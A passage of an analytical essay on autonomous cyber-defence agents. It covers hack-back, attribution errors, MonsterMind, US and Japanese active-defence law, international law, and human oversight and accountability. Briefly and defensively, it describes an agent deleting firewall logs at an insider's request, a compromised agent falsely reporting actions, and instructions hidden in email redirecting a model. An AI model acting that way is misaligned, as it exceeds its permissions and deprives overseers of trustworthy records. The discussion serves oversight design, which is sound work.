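The best argument for acting without consent is that an infected machine can harm people other than its owner. If attackers use someone's old router to hide an attack on a power company, the owner may not notice and has little reason to pay for a new one. If nobody may act on the router without the owner's permission, an owner who doesn't care can leave many other people exposed.

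This weakens the owner's claim to be left alone but does not remove it. The router may connect a medical device, or the owner may be preserving it as evidence. An outsider cannot reliably estimate C, the harm from a mistaken response, because it depends on what the machine does for its owner. Most of that harm would also fall on someone else, as with McAfee's faulty update.

A defender can often protect itself without entering someone else's machine. It can block the traffic, report the address to the internet provider and give the evidence to the authorities. If these steps fail and the harm to others is serious, a court can authorise a narrow removal of the malware. That harm is a good reason for a public authority to act, but it does not give every company's agent the right to enter the machine on its own judgement.

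An agent could still carry out part of an authorised removal. Officials would choose the action, test it and obtain the warrant, and the agent would apply it to machines that met the conditions. This would be control in advance, as McFarland describes it, with a judge setting some of the limits.

### Which limits an agent could check

Software can check some of these limits much more easily than others.

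| Limit | Can the agent check it? |
|---|---|
| The machine belongs to the defender | Usually, by comparing its cryptographic identity with an up-to-date inventory |
| The owner has agreed to this action | Yes, if there is a signed record that names the machine and the action |
| A court has authorised the action | It can check a signature, a list of targets and an expiry date, but not settle a dispute about what the order means |
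| Someone has tested the action on this type of machine | Yes, if it can identify the model and software version reliably |
| The agent has reached its cap on machines or traffic | Yes, though separate copies need a shared count or a fixed allowance each |
| The owner has received notice | It can confirm that it sent a message, but rarely that anyone read it |
| The harm to others justifies the risk to the owner | No, because this requires a judgement about people and services it cannot see |

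A person has to decide before the action starts if the agent cannot check a limit. If the agent can check it, the check should run outside the part of the agent that chooses responses, and should block the action when information is missing. A compromised machine might falsify its model number or its owner's name, so the agent also needs evidence from another source.

Welchia could check the date and look for Blaster, and both checks seem to have worked. If it had also checked for the owner's permission, it would have stopped at the first computer it tried to enter.

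## May an agent pursue an attacker into other people's networks?

Suppose the thief on the accounts laptop is real and is sending the stolen files to a dental practice's server in another country. The thief broke into that server last month, and the dentists have not noticed. The company's agent can block the server's address, but entering or disrupting the server would be hack-back, which Lawfare contrasts with lawful defence on one's own network.

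Pursuing the thief could involve very different actions:

| Action | What the agent might do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Identify the server from the company's own logs and public records | It names the wrong machine |
| Collect | Enter the server and read its logs or files | It exposes patients' records, or breaks the server by accident |
| Disrupt | Stop the thief's program or overload the server | The practice can't take bookings |
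| Destroy | Delete the stolen files or wipe the server | The practice loses its patients' records |

Tracing is harmless while the agent uses evidence it already has. But this evidence usually leads only as far as the first machine owned by a third party, because the record of who connected to that machine is stored on it. To trace the attacker further, the agent has to ask for the record or break in and take it.

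Even collecting information can damage a network. The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* repeats a story from Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). He said that NSA hackers trying to install a wiretap on Syria's network in 2012 disabled a central router by mistake and cut most of the country's links to the internet. The story rests on his word, but such an accident is plausible because installing hidden software changes the machine.

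Official policy also blurs the boundary between surveillance and operations meant to have effects. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum, distinguishes the two, but its definition of surveillance includes "manipulation or temporary disruption", provided that nobody intends it to cause physical effects or make a system unusable. An agent with permission only to collect information would need a stricter limit, such as a ban on changing anything.

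### Who is at the other end?

Attributing an attack involves finding out which machine sent the traffic, who owns it, who controls it now, and whether that person works for a state. Software can often use its logs to identify the machine. The other questions are much harder to answer, and they matter more to anyone planning a response.

The company's logs show only the last machine in what may be a long chain. The thief could connect from one country to a hijacked home router in a second country, and from there to the dentists' server in a third. Chinese state hackers used the KV botnet this way, so an agent tracing their attacks might have ended up at an American family's router.

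An error at any step leads the agent to the wrong place. If it is right 90% of the time at each of three steps, and its errors are independent, it has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of finding the true origin.

Attackers can also plant false evidence. When they flood a target with traffic, they can forge the sender's address because they don't need a reply. Attackers who are copying files need replies, but they can connect through a machine in a country they want blamed. Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, contained features copied from North Korean malware, and some early analyses blamed North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. An agent that compared the code with known malware would have had good technical reasons to retaliate against North Korea.

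Human investigators can look for evidence that the attacker did not create, such as payment records, informants' reports and intelligence from allies. Gathering it often takes months, far longer than an agent has to respond.

The threshold rule for isolating a machine also applies to counter-attacks. Suppose that shutting down a server saves the company £100,000 if the server is the thief's own, but does £2 million of harm if it belongs to a hospital. The company should shut it down only if the probability that the server is the thief's exceeds 2,000,000/2,100,000, or about 95%.

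Even perfect tracing would not protect the dentists, because their server really is receiving the stolen files. An agent that correctly traced the files there and attacked the server would harm people who were not responsible for the theft.

### MonsterMind and the Russian hospital

The best-known example of automatic hack-back is MonsterMind, an NSA programme that may never have operated. Bamford's *Edward Snowden the Most Wanted Man in the World* (2014), an interview with Snowden published in *Wired* that August, disclosed the programme. Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* quotes the main passage. The software would watch for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign attack and block the attack from entering the country. Similar programs had done this for decades, but MonsterMind would also counterattack without human involvement.

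Snowden objected that attacks often pass through computers in innocent countries. He said someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States would end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". He also feared that the country the United States hit might retaliate.

SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show* cites a leaked document as the source for the MonsterMind programme and reports that *Wired* had reviewed some of the leaked documents, but it quotes nothing from any document about MonsterMind. The most important claim, that MonsterMind would counter-attack without human approval, comes from Snowden's account. The NSA declined to comment.

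The Moscow Times (2014) reported that Snowden learned of the programme during a briefing about an NSA data centre in Utah, which does not suggest that he had worked on it. Press reports differed on how far along it was. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* repeated *Wired*'s description of it as "in the works", while The Register wrote that the NSA had developed it. Neither The Register nor SecurityWeek mentions any attack that MonsterMind had responded to.

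Snowden's objection applies to any system that attacks the apparent source of an attack, whether or not the NSA finished MonsterMind. It applies much less to a system that only blocks traffic. If MonsterMind had blocked the hospital by mistake, the hospital would have lost contact with American networks until someone corrected the error. A counter-attack might have stopped the hospital from treating patients.

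The hospital example also shows how a third country could exploit automatic retaliation. Anyone who wanted the United States and Russia to fight would only have to forge an attack by one on the other. If Russia also had a system that retaliated automatically, the forgery could start the machine-speed escalation that Haataja fears.

Snowden also objected on privacy grounds. To find the malicious traffic, the NSA would have to analyse all traffic entering the country, which he considered a seizure of private communications without a warrant. This creates a trade-off, because a government that wants to avoid hitting the wrong target has a reason to watch more of everyone's traffic.

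### American law

A private company in the United States may not enter the dentists' server, even to find out who robbed the company. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bars access to a computer without authorisation, and anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue. The law firm Cooley's alert *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains that companies have long had to defend themselves without being allowed to fight back.

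Members of Congress have tried to create an exception. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty bills of 2017 and 2019 would have given victims a defence against prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt an attack in progress or monitor the attacker's behaviour. Neither bill became law. Victims would have had to notify the FBI first, and could not have destroyed other people's data. These limits were sensible, but the bills would still have let victims decide who the attacker was.

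More recent bills would revive the letter of marque, a government licence for privateering, in which private ships attacked and captured foreign vessels. The United States last issued one in 1815, according to Lawfare, and Aspen Digital notes that the 1856 Declaration of Paris abolished privateering. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act. The bill would let the president commission "privately armed and equipped persons" to seize cybercriminals and their property abroad. Alexander Rudolph pointed out in Digital Journal that earlier hack-back proposals had stalled.

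Senator Mike Lee's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* (2026) followed in the U.S. Senate in July 2026 and deals more directly with computers. The president would license private groups to disrupt or seize the foreign assets of people and organisations on a public list. Each licence holder would post a bond and keep records for at least five years. The bill also allows bounties paid from recovered assets and protects holders from lawsuits over anything their licence expressly authorises.

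Lee's bill forbids licence holders to knowingly target American citizens or entities, but does not give foreign bystanders the same protection. Nor does it require an official to approve each operation. The bounties add to the risk for bystanders by rewarding licence holders for finding something to seize. A court might still have to decide whether a licence expressly authorised an attack on a server that its holder had wrongly identified.

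#### The memorandum of August 2026

The president created a programme by memorandum on 12 August 2026, without waiting for Congress. It allows approved companies to spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their computers on the government's behalf. Two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, run the programme. They must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts.

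An agent therefore could not choose a target and attack it under this programme, though it might carry out an operation the directors had approved. The memorandum also calls for automation "to streamline Program elements", which could speed up approvals but would not remove the need for them.

A company must stop if it discovers that an operation has gone beyond its approved limits, for example by hitting a computer in the United States or one under an American's control. This rule is useful, but it works only if the company notices. An agent that entered a server in Frankfurt would see a German address, even if a business in Ohio was renting the server.

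The directors may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that comes to believe an approved operation may have such results must tell the government immediately. The published text does not explicitly order the company to stop, although a classified annex may add detail. An agent should follow a stricter rule and stop as soon as there is reason to expect such harm.

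The memorandum's rule on attribution is also risky. It excludes groups that belong to a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction, but treats a group as independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. State hackers who posed convincingly as criminals could therefore become targets, and their government might see the American response as an attack on itself.

Even with approval, a company might still face legal action. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law-enforcement agencies, but Cooley finds it unclear how far the exemption covers a company acting for such an agency. Other countries' hacking laws would still apply, so the dentists could go to their own police.

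In mid-October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that payment and protection for the companies remained unresolved. The military may get a similar arrangement. Isenberg (2026) reports in *Senate FY27 NDAA Opens Door to Contractor Cyber Operations* that a Senate committee's defence bill includes a pilot scheme in which contractors working under US Cyber Command would gain access to computers.

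### Japan's prior approval

Japan gives the power to officials instead of companies. Its parliament passed an active cyber defence law on 16 May 2025, as *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense* reports. On 1 October 2026 the police and the military (the Self-Defense Forces) gained the power to enter servers and neutralise threats, for example by deleting harmful programs. TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) quotes a senior government figure who compared this to the ability to strike enemy bases.

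The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* describes the procedure as it stood in the bill:

1. The head of the national police appoints qualified officers.
2. An officer detects a suspected attack and considers immediate action necessary to prevent serious harm.
3. An independent commission approves the action. In an emergency, the officer may act first and notify the commission later.
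4. If the machine is abroad, the police consult the foreign minister beforehand.
5. The officer enters the machine, identifies the malware and neutralises it.

When a foreign attacker uses sophisticated methods against the government or critical infrastructure, the prime minister can bring in the military. The military also needs the commission's approval, with the same exception for emergencies.

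The exception is reasonable for an officer who seldom needs it. But an agent acts in seconds, and no commission could reply that quickly, so nearly every attack would count as an emergency. If Japan automated these operations without changing the exception, acting before the commission replies could become normal. The bill avoids this problem by giving the power to appointed officers.

The commission also oversees the collection of communications data, according to Kyodo News, quoted by Security Affairs. The law partly addresses Snowden's privacy objection to MonsterMind. It bars the collection of purely domestic communications without consent, and automatic filters are supposed to keep only data related to attacks. Critics still worry that the law conflicts with the constitutional right to secrecy of communications.

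These data powers begin almost 14 months after the power to enter servers. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) gives their start date as 23 November 2027. During that gap, officials can act against servers without one of the law's main new sources of evidence about who is using them. They can still use other evidence, including the incident reports that critical infrastructure operators must now submit.

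The American and Japanese schemes differ most in who checks the choice of target:

| Scheme | Who may enter the machine | Who approves the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Active Cyber Defense Certainty bills | The victim | Nobody, though the victim must notify the FBI |
| Lee's bill | Licensed private groups | The president licenses the group, but need not approve each operation |
| US memorandum of 2026 | Vetted companies | The programme's two directors |
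| Japan's law | Appointed police officers and the military | An independent commission, except in emergencies |

Of the four programmes, only Japan's normally requires approval from a body separate from those running the operation. The directors of the American programme must judge operations on which its success depends, though they need a court's authorisation when the law requires it. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026), the Japanese commission will also assess whether the government's actions were appropriate. The commission has existed only since April, so there is little record by which to judge it.

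### The case for hitting back

Supporters of hack-back point out that a thief blocked by a company can try again the next day from another address at almost no cost, while the company has to keep paying for its defences. If defenders could wreck an attacker's tools, each attempt would become more expensive. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation makes this argument for Japan's law, whose purpose it describes as raising the technical and operational costs of aggression.

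Supporters add that the police are too slow. Lee's bill cites criminals who steal digital money, launder it and cash it out around the world within hours. Investigators may need help from a foreign government that takes months to reply or never replies. Private companies run most of the internet's infrastructure and employ many of the people best able to act.

In *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, security expert Schneier (2026) calls hack-back "an incredibly dumb idea". He accepts that counter-attack is an old and powerful tactic in war, but regards it as revenge in peacetime. That is a good objection to punishing a thief after the theft, but it is less convincing when the theft is still in progress or the victim only wants to recover its money.

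A more practical weakness of the argument about costs is that attackers often use machines they do not own. Wiping the dentists' server might delay the thief by a few minutes while the practice loses years of records. Hack-back would hurt attackers more if it hit servers they had built or rented for themselves, but a defender has to solve the attribution problem before it can reliably target those servers.

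Speed is a weaker argument for automation than it appears. If stolen money takes hours to disappear, a government official on night duty could still approve an attempt to stop it. If the thief has stolen files, even an agent may be too late, because copying them can take seconds. Deleting the files from the dentists' server would not rule out other copies.

The argument from private expertise is stronger, because companies may well have better tools and more skilled staff than the police. The American memorandum is a way to use them, but it does not follow that a company should choose its own targets. The police or an intelligence service may already be watching the same server, and a private attack could warn the thief and destroy evidence. The memorandum requires agencies to check operations against each other's work. A company's agent acting alone could not do this, because it would have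 no access to information about secret investigations.

The best case is therefore for officials to approve the disruption of servers that attackers run themselves, with companies supplying the tools and skills.

### Chaos crosses a border

States have more freedom than companies, but they also have obligations to each other. Haataja examines these obligations using a hypothetical system called Chaos, a more dangerous version of Mayhem. State A uses Chaos to protect its government systems and critical infrastructure. When State B attacks and blocking the traffic doesn't work, Chaos acts against computers in B without human approval.

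Three rules of international law matter most:

- **Sovereignty** is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there.
- **Non-intervention** forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy.
- **The ban on the use of force**, in the UN Charter, covers cyber operations whose scale and effects are comparable to those of physical force. A state may use force in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation or with the other state's consent.

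Haataja argues that legality depends mainly on what Chaos does, not on whether a person or a program made the decision. State A is responsible even if Chaos malfunctions. A's intention matters under the rule of non-intervention, because coercion has to be deliberate, but not under the rules on sovereignty or the use of force. The law treats Chaos as a tool, so the relevant intention is the state's in designing and using it.

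| What Chaos does | Main rule | Does intent matter? | What Chaos would have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces the attack into B's computers | Sovereignty | No | Which country the computer is in, and whether entering it will change anything |
| Disrupts a computer in B | Sovereignty, and perhaps non-intervention | Only for non-intervention | How far the disruption will spread |
| Causes serious physical damage | Ban on the use of force | No | What the computer controls |
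| Uses force in self-defence | The exception for self-defence | Not A's alone: the facts must justify force | Whether B is responsible, how serious its attack is, and whether force is necessary and proportionate |
| Uses force before an attack | Anticipatory self-defence | B's does, because B must be committed to attacking | What B plans to do, and whether A has another way to stop it |

Tracing, as Haataja describes it, includes entering computers in B to find out who is behind the attack. Few states would regard this as a violation of sovereignty, because international law has few rules on peacetime spying. But if Chaos accidentally disables a computer while searching it, A may have violated B's sovereignty.

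**Disruption.** A is more likely to violate B's sovereignty if Chaos shuts down the server that B is using, though states disagree on how serious the effects must be. A violates the principle of non-intervention if it has designed Chaos to keep a ministry offline until B changes its foreign policy, but not if it only wants the attack to end.

Haataja's analysis leaves out two possible justifications, countermeasures and necessity. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a wronged state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. It might excuse A's disruption, but only if B was responsible for the attack, not if criminals in B were acting alone. Necessity can sometimes excuse an act that is the only way to prevent a grave and imminent danger, but whether it applies would be just as hard for Chaos to assess. Disruption may therefore be lawful more often than the stages alone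 suggest.

**Physical damage.** Suppose the server also controls a factory's cooling system, and shutting down the server destroys the machinery. A has then probably used force unlawfully, even if Chaos did not detect the connection and its designers never intended such damage. An agent that cannot find out what a computer controls cannot safely rule out this result.

A may use force in self-defence if B's operation amounts to an armed attack. Britain's examples include interference with a nuclear reactor that causes widespread loss of life, and disabling air traffic control so that a civilian aircraft crashes. Most states think an armed attack must be more serious than other uses of force, but the United States applies the same threshold to both. Chaos's response to an attack could therefore be lawful in the view of the United States but unlawful in the view of most other states.

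Chaos would have to establish that B was responsible in fact and in law. It would have to estimate deaths, injuries and destruction, then conclude that neither blocking the attack nor peaceful means such as negotiation would work. Network data could show that a hospital's computers had failed, but not how many patients had died as a result.

Haataja accepts that programmers could build some thresholds into Chaos. If Chaos could make all the necessary judgements correctly, its response could be lawful in principle. But calling something an armed attack is also a political decision. A government might decide not to call it one to avoid a war, and it would lose that choice if Chaos had already responded.

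In the last stage, Chaos finds malware from B in A's power grid at a time of tension between the two countries. The malware would let B cut off the electricity. Customary law allows anticipatory self-defence, meaning force used before an attack, only in very narrow circumstances. Australia's former attorney-general George Brandis described these as cases where the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim will lose its last chance to defend itself unless it acts.

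Brandis gave the example of a cyber attack that could begin "in a split second" and kill many people. Such an attack is the best argument for letting software decide, because a person would have no time to. But once Chaos has found the malware, A can probably delete it, so force against B is hard to justify as necessary. B may also have placed the malware there as an option, without having decided to use it. Haataja considers automatic action at this stage extremely problematic. That seems right, because Chaos would have to infer a government's intentions from a program in a power station.

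### France, New Zealand and Britain

The states where an agent might enter a network do not agree on when an intrusion is unlawful. Suppose Chaos enters a company's server, copies a log and leaves without disrupting anything.

If the server is in France, the intrusion alone appears to violate French sovereignty under France's position. Iran takes a similar view. New Zealand accepts that cyber operations can violate sovereignty, but not that every unauthorised intrusion does, so copying the log there would probably be lawful. Britain does not regard sovereignty as a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. It would consider only whether Chaos had used force or coercive intervention, and copying a log is neither.

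If Chaos shut the server down for a day, France's objection would be stronger, and New Zealand's answer would depend on how serious the effects were. Britain might still see no violation of international law, although the intrusion could break British criminal law.

More states have moved towards treating sovereignty as a rule. The United States has abandoned a 2017 position that resembled Britain's. The African Union's Common African Position of 2024 treats any unauthorised access by one state to computer infrastructure in another's territory as unlawful. This strict view now has much broader support than when only France and Iran held it.

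A designer could make Chaos follow the strictest position everywhere, but then it could hardly trace anyone abroad. Applying a different limit in each country would require Chaos to know where every server is. That is difficult with cloud services, and the attacker may have chosen a location to mislead whoever is tracing the attack.

### Why a planned attack may carry less legal risk

Haataja concludes that automatic hack-back, though defensive, is legally riskier than a planned offensive operation. People planning an offensive operation choose the target, study it and predict the effects, as Stuxnet's developers did. Lawyers can review the plan before the operation starts.

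When an agent hacks back automatically, the attacker chooses when it responds and may also choose its target by routing the attack through someone else's computer. Chaos has to establish the facts, decide which rules apply and select a lawful response while the attack continues, and having a defensive purpose does not make any of those judgements easier.

This comparison assumes that planners work carefully and that the software behaves as expected. A reckless offensive operation could be far worse than a cautious response, so the conclusion is only about how the two usually differ in preparation. It does not mean that offensive operations are generally lawful.

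Japan and the United States have adopted rules since Haataja's paper appeared in 2024, though not in response to it. The rules leave people to make some of the judgements that Haataja considers hardest for software. Japanese police consult the foreign minister before acting abroad, and the directors of the American programme cannot approve a use of force. Neither scheme expressly authorises an agent to hack back on its own.

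A state could reduce the risk by preparing its responses the way it prepares offensive operations. Officials could spend months listing the servers a hostile group runs, studying what each one does, and approving a specific action against it. The agent would act only if an attack came from a server on the list. But the list can go out of date. If a clinic had since rented one of the servers, the agent might have to break in to find out.

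## Who oversees an agent that acts faster than people can?

If officials approve a server as a target and a clinic rents it before the agent attacks months later, the officials will learn of the mistake only after the attack. Overseeing such an agent means setting its limits beforehand, watching it closely enough to intervene, and determining afterwards what it did and who is accountable.

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents' abilities are growing faster than people's means of controlling them. The paper, by researchers at the US Army's research institute for cyber operations at West Point, calls this the "control deficit" and describes it as a vicious circle. Operators don't trust unreliable agents, so organisations put off using them, and lawmakers then lack the experience to write good rules. Meanwhile, attackers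 adopt the same technology, which puts defenders under pressure to deploy agents that are still unreliable.

The circle is plausible but easier to break than this suggests. An organisation can gain experience by running an agent in shadow mode or letting it isolate only a few laptops. The analysis is also based on reading and three months of weekly discussions rather than measurements, so each gap in oversight needs checking separately.

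### Rules that leave cyber agents out

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover cyber agents. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) excluded "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", and the department kept an exclusion for cyber capabilities when it updated the directive in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) highlighted the exclusion.

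In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Anyone relying on the exclusion should check that the revision has kept it. Just Security recommends changes on other matters, such as how narrowly an operator must define a group of targets.

The exclusion makes little difference for most defensive agents, because the directive governs weapons and an agent that isolates a laptop is not a weapon. It matters for a military agent like Chaos, which could damage computers in another country. Its commanders would still have to obey the rules on the use of force, but not the directive's requirement that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Extending that requirement to cyber agents would have limited effect, because nobody has formally defined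 the phrase. American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

The United States is encouraging the use of such agents. Its national cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption, as quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Dotterrer and colleagues find that recent executive orders encouraged AI without creating new policies, laws or authorities for its use in cyber operations. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* argues that military ethicists have paid too little attention to the risk of losing control of these agents.

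#### Two sets of UN talks

Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed autonomous weapons and cyberspace separately. The weapons talks began with a mandate that states agreed to in 2013. Just Security reports that government experts were still debating draft text in 2025 and that states have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.

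The cyberspace talks concern how states should behave towards each other. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that these talks do not address defensive software that acts by itself, most of which private companies will run. If a power company's agent blocks traffic and disrupts a network abroad, neither set of talks offers much guidance. Talks on lethal weapons are the wrong place to settle this, but the cyberspace talks could cover who must warn whom when an agent's action crosses a border.

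This gap in responsibility exists for private operators but is smaller for states. On Haataja's analysis, a state can violate another's sovereignty by accident, so it cannot escape responsibility by showing that nobody chose the action. Yazdinejad and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that sovereignty depends on identifiable human intent.

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mainly by their use, and most of its duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out in a July 2026 paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe that the Act has no separate category for agents. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

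The Act's text also leaves out much civilian security software. Annex III classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. But under recital 55, in the Act's preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding as articles are. An agent that only defends a water company's network is therefore probably not high-risk under that heading, even if a false positive could stop the pumps. The answer might be different for an agent that also controls the pumps.

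If an autonomous cyber agent counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, it must keep automatic logs and let people halt it safely. Organisations that use it must also assign competent people to oversee it. These duties do not apply to agents outside the high-risk category, although other European laws still require operators of essential services to manage their cyber risks.

Csernatoni and Pawlak criticise European rules more broadly for checking products mainly before they go on sale. An agent that passes an assessment today may behave less safely next month, once it has new tools or works in a different environment. Ordinary software can also change after approval, as it did when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed customers' computers in 2024, but an agent may change its behaviour without an update. The paper therefore recommends runtime oversight, which means monitoring agents while they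 work and being able to restrict or suspend them.

### Can a person on the loop keep up?

Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a "governance latency gap", in which safe operation requires action faster than people can judge or authorise it. In their example, an electricity grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, but people take minutes or hours to pass a decision up the chain of command.

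Those times are descriptive rather than measured, and according to the paper, fully agentic defence is still largely conceptual or at an early stage. Speed alone is not new, since protective relays have disconnected faulty power lines in fractions of a second for decades without anyone approving each disconnection. But a relay follows a fixed rule, while an agent chooses among several responses, so its choice is harder to check in advance.

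Britain's AI Security Institute reports that on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The data came from the evaluation whose agents had targeted real people and organisations. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. That seems quick for an unexpected problem, but the hour excludes the time before anyone noticed. One incident at a specialist institute is also weak evidence of how fast an ordinary company would respond.

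At the average rate of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, one action every 22 seconds, an agent would take about 160 actions in that hour. Whether this makes supervision useless depends on how soon those actions do harm. The ratio in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* counts only the time for review, but a person on the loop also has to notice the mistake and stop the agent. That person can prevent harm only if

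time to notice + time to understand + time to stop the agent < time until serious harm

Suppose an analyst needs 10 minutes to notice a mistake, 15 to understand it, and 5 to stop and reverse it, for a total of 30 minutes. The times in this table are also invented.

| Mistaken action | Time until serious harm | Can the analyst prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a sales laptop at midnight | Eight hours, when its owner starts work | Yes |
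| Blocking a supplier's address | Two hours, when orders run late | Yes |
| Disabling a hospital's login system | Five minutes | No |
| Disconnecting a substation | Less than a second | No |
| Wiping a server that has no backup | Immediate | No |

In the last three cases, the analyst on the loop supervises in name only. The analyst may still shorten a hospital's outage or a power cut, but cannot prevent either. These actions need approval beforehand or a technical limit that the agent cannot override. SecODD's override measure would reveal this problem if it used a suitable deadline.

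An agent can take too many actions for people to check, even when each one is slow to do harm. If an analyst needs five minutes to check an action, they can check 12 an hour. Checking 160 actions in an hour would take 14 analysts, which would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

Longer explanations do not necessarily help. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research in which too much explanation overloaded the people overseeing AI in high-risk settings. Other research found that explanations work best when they include the system's confidence and arrive through the channels a team already uses. An agent that writes a page about each blocked address may therefore be harder to supervise than one that sends a short message about the three blocks it is least sure of.

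Supervisors also need the authority to act. An NCSC blog post republished by New Business advises organisations to make sure the people responsible for an agent are "empowered and incentivised to intervene". An analyst who expects to be blamed for switching off the defences during an attack may wait too long to do so.

Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the agency recommends deciding first how much autonomy an agent needs, then whether people should be in, on or out of the loop, based on what could happen if the agent behaved unexpectedly. The NCSC suggests starting experiments during office hours and adding nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. That is sensible, but the argument for automatic containment is strongest at night. A company could extend the agent's hours separately for each action, letting it isolate sales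 laptops at night long before letting it act on servers.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose a manufacturer of medical supplies pays a monitoring firm to protect its network, and the firm uses an agent made by a software vendor. At two in the morning the agent mistakenly isolates the server that handles deliveries, and several hospitals run short of supplies.

Yazdinejad and colleagues say that responsibility in such cases is spread across designers, vendors, operators and owners, and may not trace back to one human decision. Choices made by all three organisations led to the delivery server being isolated, though nobody decided to isolate it.

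| Organisation | What it chose | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | To release a new version of the detector the day before | Testing the detector and warning customers about the change |
| Monitoring firm | To leave the agent unattended overnight | Stopping mistakes within the agreed time |
| Manufacturer | To let the agent isolate any server | The agent's permissions and the decision to use it |

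Many people are responsible here, but each organisation can blame the other two, and the hospitals may be unable to prove which choice mattered most. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a similar problem within a single system. When several agents divide a task such as approving payments, scattered logs and long chains of decisions can hide which component caused an error.

The NCSC's post says that people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access it receives, its safeguards and the consequences. Before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should settle who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. This would remove much of the confusion inside the manufacturer, but contracts would have to bind the vendor and the monitoring firm. A contract could also name one company to compensate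 the hospitals and later recover the money from the others, so the hospitals don't have to wait for the dispute to end.

The developer of the underlying AI model may be a fourth party. Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that organisations cannot substitute a developer's safety certificate for their own precautions, because an attacker can redirect even a carefully trained model with instructions hidden in an email or document. The developer should answer for known weaknesses in the model, but it did not decide to connect the agent to the delivery server.

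### Records that an agent or an intruder could alter

Investigators need reliable records to divide responsibility fairly. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives a hypothetical example of how those records could be lost. A company lets an agent install software updates and gives it broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs, although the insider does not.

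The guidance recommends running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. An agent still has to report what it has done, so it could send each entry to a separate collector that accepts new entries but no changes. The collector can also link the entries:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, H is a function that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An intruder who controlled the collector could recalculate them all, so the company should keep copies of recent fingerprints somewhere else.

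The fingerprints reveal tampering but cannot show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it. A compromised agent could report that it had blocked an address when it had not. The guidance therefore recommends several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against other logs. The NCSC similarly advises keeping the agent's transcripts together with access logs and network traffic records, where possible in a form that nobody can change.

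Accurate logs can also be misleading. In another of the guidance's examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. Giving each agent its own identity would not be enough to solve this, because the logs also need to show who or what requested each action.

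Better logs would let investigators establish what an agent did, but recording why it acted is harder still. Lohn and colleagues, in their report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute, want agents to archive their reasons as well as their decisions. But a reinforcement-learning agent's policy consists of numbers in a neural network, which people find difficult to interpret. Dotterrer and colleagues note that nobody has yet validated the methods for explaining such policies in live defence. A language-model agent may respond differently to the same prompt, so investigators may be unable to reproduce its decision.

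### When the declared limits do not hold

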